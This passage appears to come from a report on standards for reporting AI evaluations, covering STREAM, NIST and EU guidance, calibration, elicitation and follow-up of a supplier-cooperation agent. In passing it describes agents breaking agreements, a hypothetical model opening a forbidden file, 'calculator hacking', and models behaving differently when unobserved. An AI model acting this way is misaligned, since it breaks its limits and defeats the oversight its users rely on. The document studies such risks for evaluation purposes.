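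STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation (the effort made to bring out a model's abilities), the model's results, comparison with people, and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, so 23 apply to a test that has a human baseline and is graded only by a model. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Only information in the model report itself counts, so a developer has to include the human baseline even if it appears in the original benchmark paper. As with TRIPOD+AI, a report on a bad test can still get full marks.

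Developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they decided this before running the test. The older checklists have no close counterpart to this criterion. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, novices score 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The test is probably much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60 per cent very likely lacks the skill. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so more testing is needed.

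A model that can't answer easy questions about laboratory technique is unlikely to manage harder ones, so that result supports a conclusion without a follow-up. The same reasoning is less convincing for cooperation. Suppose the team includes games in which keeping an agreement also earns more points. An agent that breaks agreements even in these games seems a poor choice for dealing with suppliers, but it may behave quite differently at work if it treated the game as a puzzle.

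It is too early to judge STREAM's effect. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports with the standard, but all three came out before it did. The reports can serve as a baseline for a later audit.

### Guidance from public bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance was apparently still a draft in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language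 Models* (2026) linked to the initial version.

The International Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its document builds on NIST's draft and advises outside evaluators on using existing tests. It excludes agentic evaluations, propensity evaluations (tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways) and the interpretation of results. A cooperation test is a propensity evaluation and often an agentic one, so its developers can use the advice on method but will find little help with interpreting their scores.

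Another NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides templates for documenting datasets and models, which NIST plans to submit as a proposed international standard. The templates don't cover whole AI systems, so they leave out the instructions and tools that turn a model into a purchasing agent. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to what the company needs, because it helps organisations design their own assessments of the real-world effects of AI systems, including agents. Comments on it closed only on 6 October 2026.

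The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. It too covers models, not systems. The International Network points out that the code's third appendix requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. Signatories also submit a report on the model before release and update it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These reports aren't necessarily public, so a company choosing an agent may not see all of this evidence.

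### TRIPOD-LLM, factsheets and cards

Uptake of TRIPOD-LLM, the extension of TRIPOD for language models in health care, varies. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* includes a completed checklist that shows where the paper covers each item. But *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies and found that only one cited the guideline. None of the eight gave its prompts in full, and three didn't describe them at all. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to the 23 studies it reviewed and found that most explained their background and aims adequately, but they often left out details of the prompts and seldom shared code.

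Other researchers have designed short standard forms to accompany any evaluation. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) provides a questionnaire on an evaluation's context, scope, structure, method and alignment. The paper includes completed questionnaires for the benchmarks ImageNet, HumanEval and MT-Bench, which shows that the form can describe quite different tests, though not that other people would give the same answers.

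*Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws its five-part framework from a review of 52 papers. It also reports interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff about which items they needed and which were only helpful. Asking the same question about the older checklists could shorten them too, since a company choosing an agent may need the breach rate but not the temperature setting. The project's online platform implements only some of the framework's items.

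### The new rules beside the old ones

The table compares the older documents with STREAM and the International Network's guidance on five points.

| Point | Older documents | STREAM | Network guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended interpretation | Construct, population and use | Capability, threat, and scores that would rule the capability in or out | Objective and construct, defined in advance; interpretation of results excluded |
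| Uncertainty | Standard errors or confidence intervals | Uncertainty measures and number of runs | Standard errors or intervals, with several trials per item |
| Criterion evidence | Definition, source and timing of the outcome | Known differences between the test and real-world capability | Whether the benchmark predicts an outcome; no rules for a follow-up |
| Calibration | Optional in RAGEE; an example of a measure in TRIPOD+AI | Predictions about near-term performance, but no check against observed rates | Calibration of the grader only |
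| Conflicts of interest | Funding, authorship of the test and financial interests | No criterion | No provision |

The new rules are at least as strong as the old ones on the first two points. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST also applied a family of statistical models to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that the statistical models often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

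The most developed proposal on calibration is Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which recommends asking agents how confident they are and comparing their answers with what happens. If an agent says it is 90 per cent sure of meeting its delivery dates but meets only 60 per cent of them, a company using it shouldn't rely on it to ask for help when a delivery is at risk. This comparison tests the agent's stated confidence, but not whether a cooperation score of 70 corresponds to the breach rate given in a test manual. To check that, someone still has to count breaches.

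The comment also warns that wrong answer keys distort calibration more than accuracy. An agent that is confident and right will look overconfident if the key marks it wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from one customer-service benchmark, almost every agent scored better on self-knowledge.

None of STREAM's 28 criteria requires authors to disclose their interests, including payments. This is odd, because McCaslin and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's selective funding of research and Merck's concealment of data about its drug Vioxx as reasons for more transparency. Readers of a system card know that the developer has an interest in the result, but they may not know who paid an outside evaluator or on what terms.

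The EU Code instead addresses the problem by requiring independent evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories need not use them if the model is already proven comparably safe or if reasonable efforts to find them fail. Independent evaluators may still depend on the developer, so a declaration of interests would be useful even under the Code.

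### Elicitation, contamination, compute and access

The older documents barely cover elicitation, because a person usually takes a test once and tries to do well. Someone evaluating an AI model can rewrite the prompt until the model does better. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU Code requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. Without such a requirement, a developer could report that a model can't do something when nobody had seriously tried to get it to.

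Too much tuning causes the opposite error. Suppose the team tries ten prompts on the same 75 games and the agent's true cooperation rate is 70 per cent with each. The best prompt will appear to produce about 78 per cent by luck. The International Network therefore recommends keeping separate items for the final result, typically 20 to 30 per cent of the total, though it calls this only a rule of thumb because the absolute number of items matters more. With 100 games, that might leave 25 for the final result, and the 95 per cent interval would widen from ±9 points to ±18.

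Elicitation also has a different purpose in a cooperation test. A prompt that brings out an agent's best conduct shows that the agent can cooperate, but the company wants to know how it will behave under ordinary and bad instructions. The team should report the score under the instructions the company is likely to use, and separately the worst score it found and how many prompts it tried. Astra's results in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises show how much the instructions can matter.

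The same model can score differently depending on its computing budget. A model that solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts has a 67 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. A report should state the number of attempts and the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering.

Evaluators can keep test items private to reduce contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on those items. In July 2026, NIST began a programme that tests models on hidden datasets in an isolated environment, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The programme covers models that handle both images and text, on subjects such as genomics, so it doesn't yet help with cooperation tests.

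An outside evaluator's conclusions depend on how much access they have to the model. Under the EU Code, adequate access can include a model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. An evaluator who sees only the agent's messages can't tell an honest mistake from a planned breach. STREAM also has a criterion on how long the developer allowed for interpreting results before deployment. Limits on testing time, such as Apollo's three days with Astra, are worth reporting because they also restrict what an evaluator can conclude.

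### The case for borrowing

AI evaluators have already borrowed much from psychology. The International Network uses the term "construct validity" and defines a construct as an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) draws on psychology, statistics, economics and biology. The remaining dispute is mainly about whether to adopt the more demanding requirements, such as a measured outcome and a follow-up.

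The main argument for applying these testing standards to AI evaluations is still that predictions about agents and people can fail in the same ways. The requirements based on arithmetic also apply without assuming that models have minds or personalities.

The 2025 paper *Position* argues against giving human tests to AI systems. Its argument is a reason to be wary of the tests themselves but to borrow the methods for checking them. Evaluators can find out whether a questionnaire's items work differently in models only by checking its internal structure, as the Standards recommend.

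### Models that change before the follow-up ends

The strongest objection to a 90-day follow-up is that the model may be replaced before the study ends. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, then GPT-5.6 Sol, and then Astra in September. If the leading model changed every seven weeks, the follow-up would end almost six weeks after the model it studied had been replaced, and its results would be accurate for a model that many customers had stopped using.

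However, a company may keep using an agent that works well long after a better model appears, and a 90-day result is still useful to that company.

Developers can also shorten the follow-up by watching more agents. In the earlier example, 36 agents over 90 days gave 3,240 agent-days. About 230 agents would give as many in two weeks, and copies of a model are much easier to add than patients. OpenAI used a similar period to check its forecasts for GPT-5.4. But a two-week study covers only agreements that fall due in that time. The team could count early signs of trouble, such as an unconfirmed delivery date, but only if these signs usually preceded a breach in older data.

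Another solution is to pool evidence across model versions, treating each version as one trial of the test. Suppose the manual predicted 20, 30 and 25 breaches per 1,000 agreements for three successive versions, and companies observed 24, 33 and 30. The observed rates were 1.2, 1.1 and 1.2 times the predictions. If the manual predicts 22 for the next version, multiplying by the average of these ratios gives a better forecast of about 26.

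The uncertainty depends on the number of versions as well as the number of agreements. With three versions, a 95 per cent prediction interval for the new one runs from about 19 to 32; with ten versions and the same spread, it would run from about 23 to 29. Both intervals assume that the new version differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, which may be false if a new kind of misbehaviour appears. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking shows how large a single error can be. A pooled report should therefore list what changed between versions and show the largest past error beside the average.

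### No settled population of agents

Researchers cannot randomly sample AI agents the way psychologists can sample, for example, adults applying for a job. One model can run as a single agent or a million, and changing its instructions arguably creates a different agent. This is a serious problem because reliability coefficients and AUCs both depend on which agents are in the sample.

For a claim about one product, the team can sample situations instead of agents. The population might be all agreements that this version, with these instructions and tools, makes with European suppliers in October. This population is narrow, but the company can check whether it matches its own plans, and a random sample of those agreements gives the confidence interval a clear meaning.

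Claims about agents in general are harder to support. The team can develop its scoring on models from every provider but one, test it on the remaining provider's models, and repeat this for each provider. If the score predicts breaches only when models from the same provider were in the development data, a company shouldn't trust it for a new provider's models. This procedure is better than calculating one correlation across whichever models were available, though it can't cover models that don't yet exist.

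### Warnings that can't wait

Full reporting takes time, and a developer that discovers dangerous behaviour should tell people before it has finished a follow-up study. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation can slow a release but add that it can also speed one up by making information easier for staff to find. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of STREAM's criteria. Measuring the outcome that an evaluation is meant to predict takes months, so the delay comes mostly from doing the study.

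Developers can avoid the problem by reporting in stages. The first notice could be as short as this:

> In 3 of 200 simulated negotiations, version 2.1 of our model opened a file it had been instructed not to read. Two people have checked those three transcripts. We have not checked the other 197 or compared the simulation with real use. We will publish both results by 1 June.

Three confirmed cases are enough to support the notice's only claim, that the model can do this. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, since the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 4.3 per cent even if the other 197 transcripts contain no further cases. The developer could add a full account of the test at release and observed rates a month later. The EU Code already requires developers to update their report as risks change, so that report could include the notice and both additions.

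Claims that a model is safe should be held to a stricter standard than warnings, because a false warning may keep the company from using a good agent for a few weeks, while a false claim of safety could expose its suppliers to a bad one for much longer. A developer that says its model is safe to deploy should either have the outcome data or give the date when it will publish them.

Staged reports still depend on the developer to supply the outcomes. STREAM's rule for hazardous details suggests a partial solution. Developers may withhold such details if they show them to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. A developer could similarly give an institute the breach counts and a sample of transcripts, and let it announce whether the forecast was right.

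### Requirements with no workable form yet

For some claims, nobody has found an acceptable criterion. Researchers can't test a score for biological risk by waiting to see whether someone carries out an attack, because a year without one is about as likely whether the model is harmless or slightly raises a very small risk. Rule-out scores and studies of safe substitute tasks are the best evidence available, and a developer that uses them should say that it has no data to calibrate its estimate of real-world risk.

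Follow-ups also can't settle what a model would do if it were confident nobody was watching, since someone has to watch to record the outcome. Auditing randomly chosen logs later may help if the model can't tell which ones will be read, but a capable model might assume that people could read any of them.

General guidance on following AI systems after release is scarce too. After three workshops and a literature review on monitoring deployed systems, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. Until such guidance exists, the team with the 100 games can use RAGEE's items on time at risk and sources of outcome data, but it will have to decide for itself how to handle an agent whose model changes halfway through a contract.
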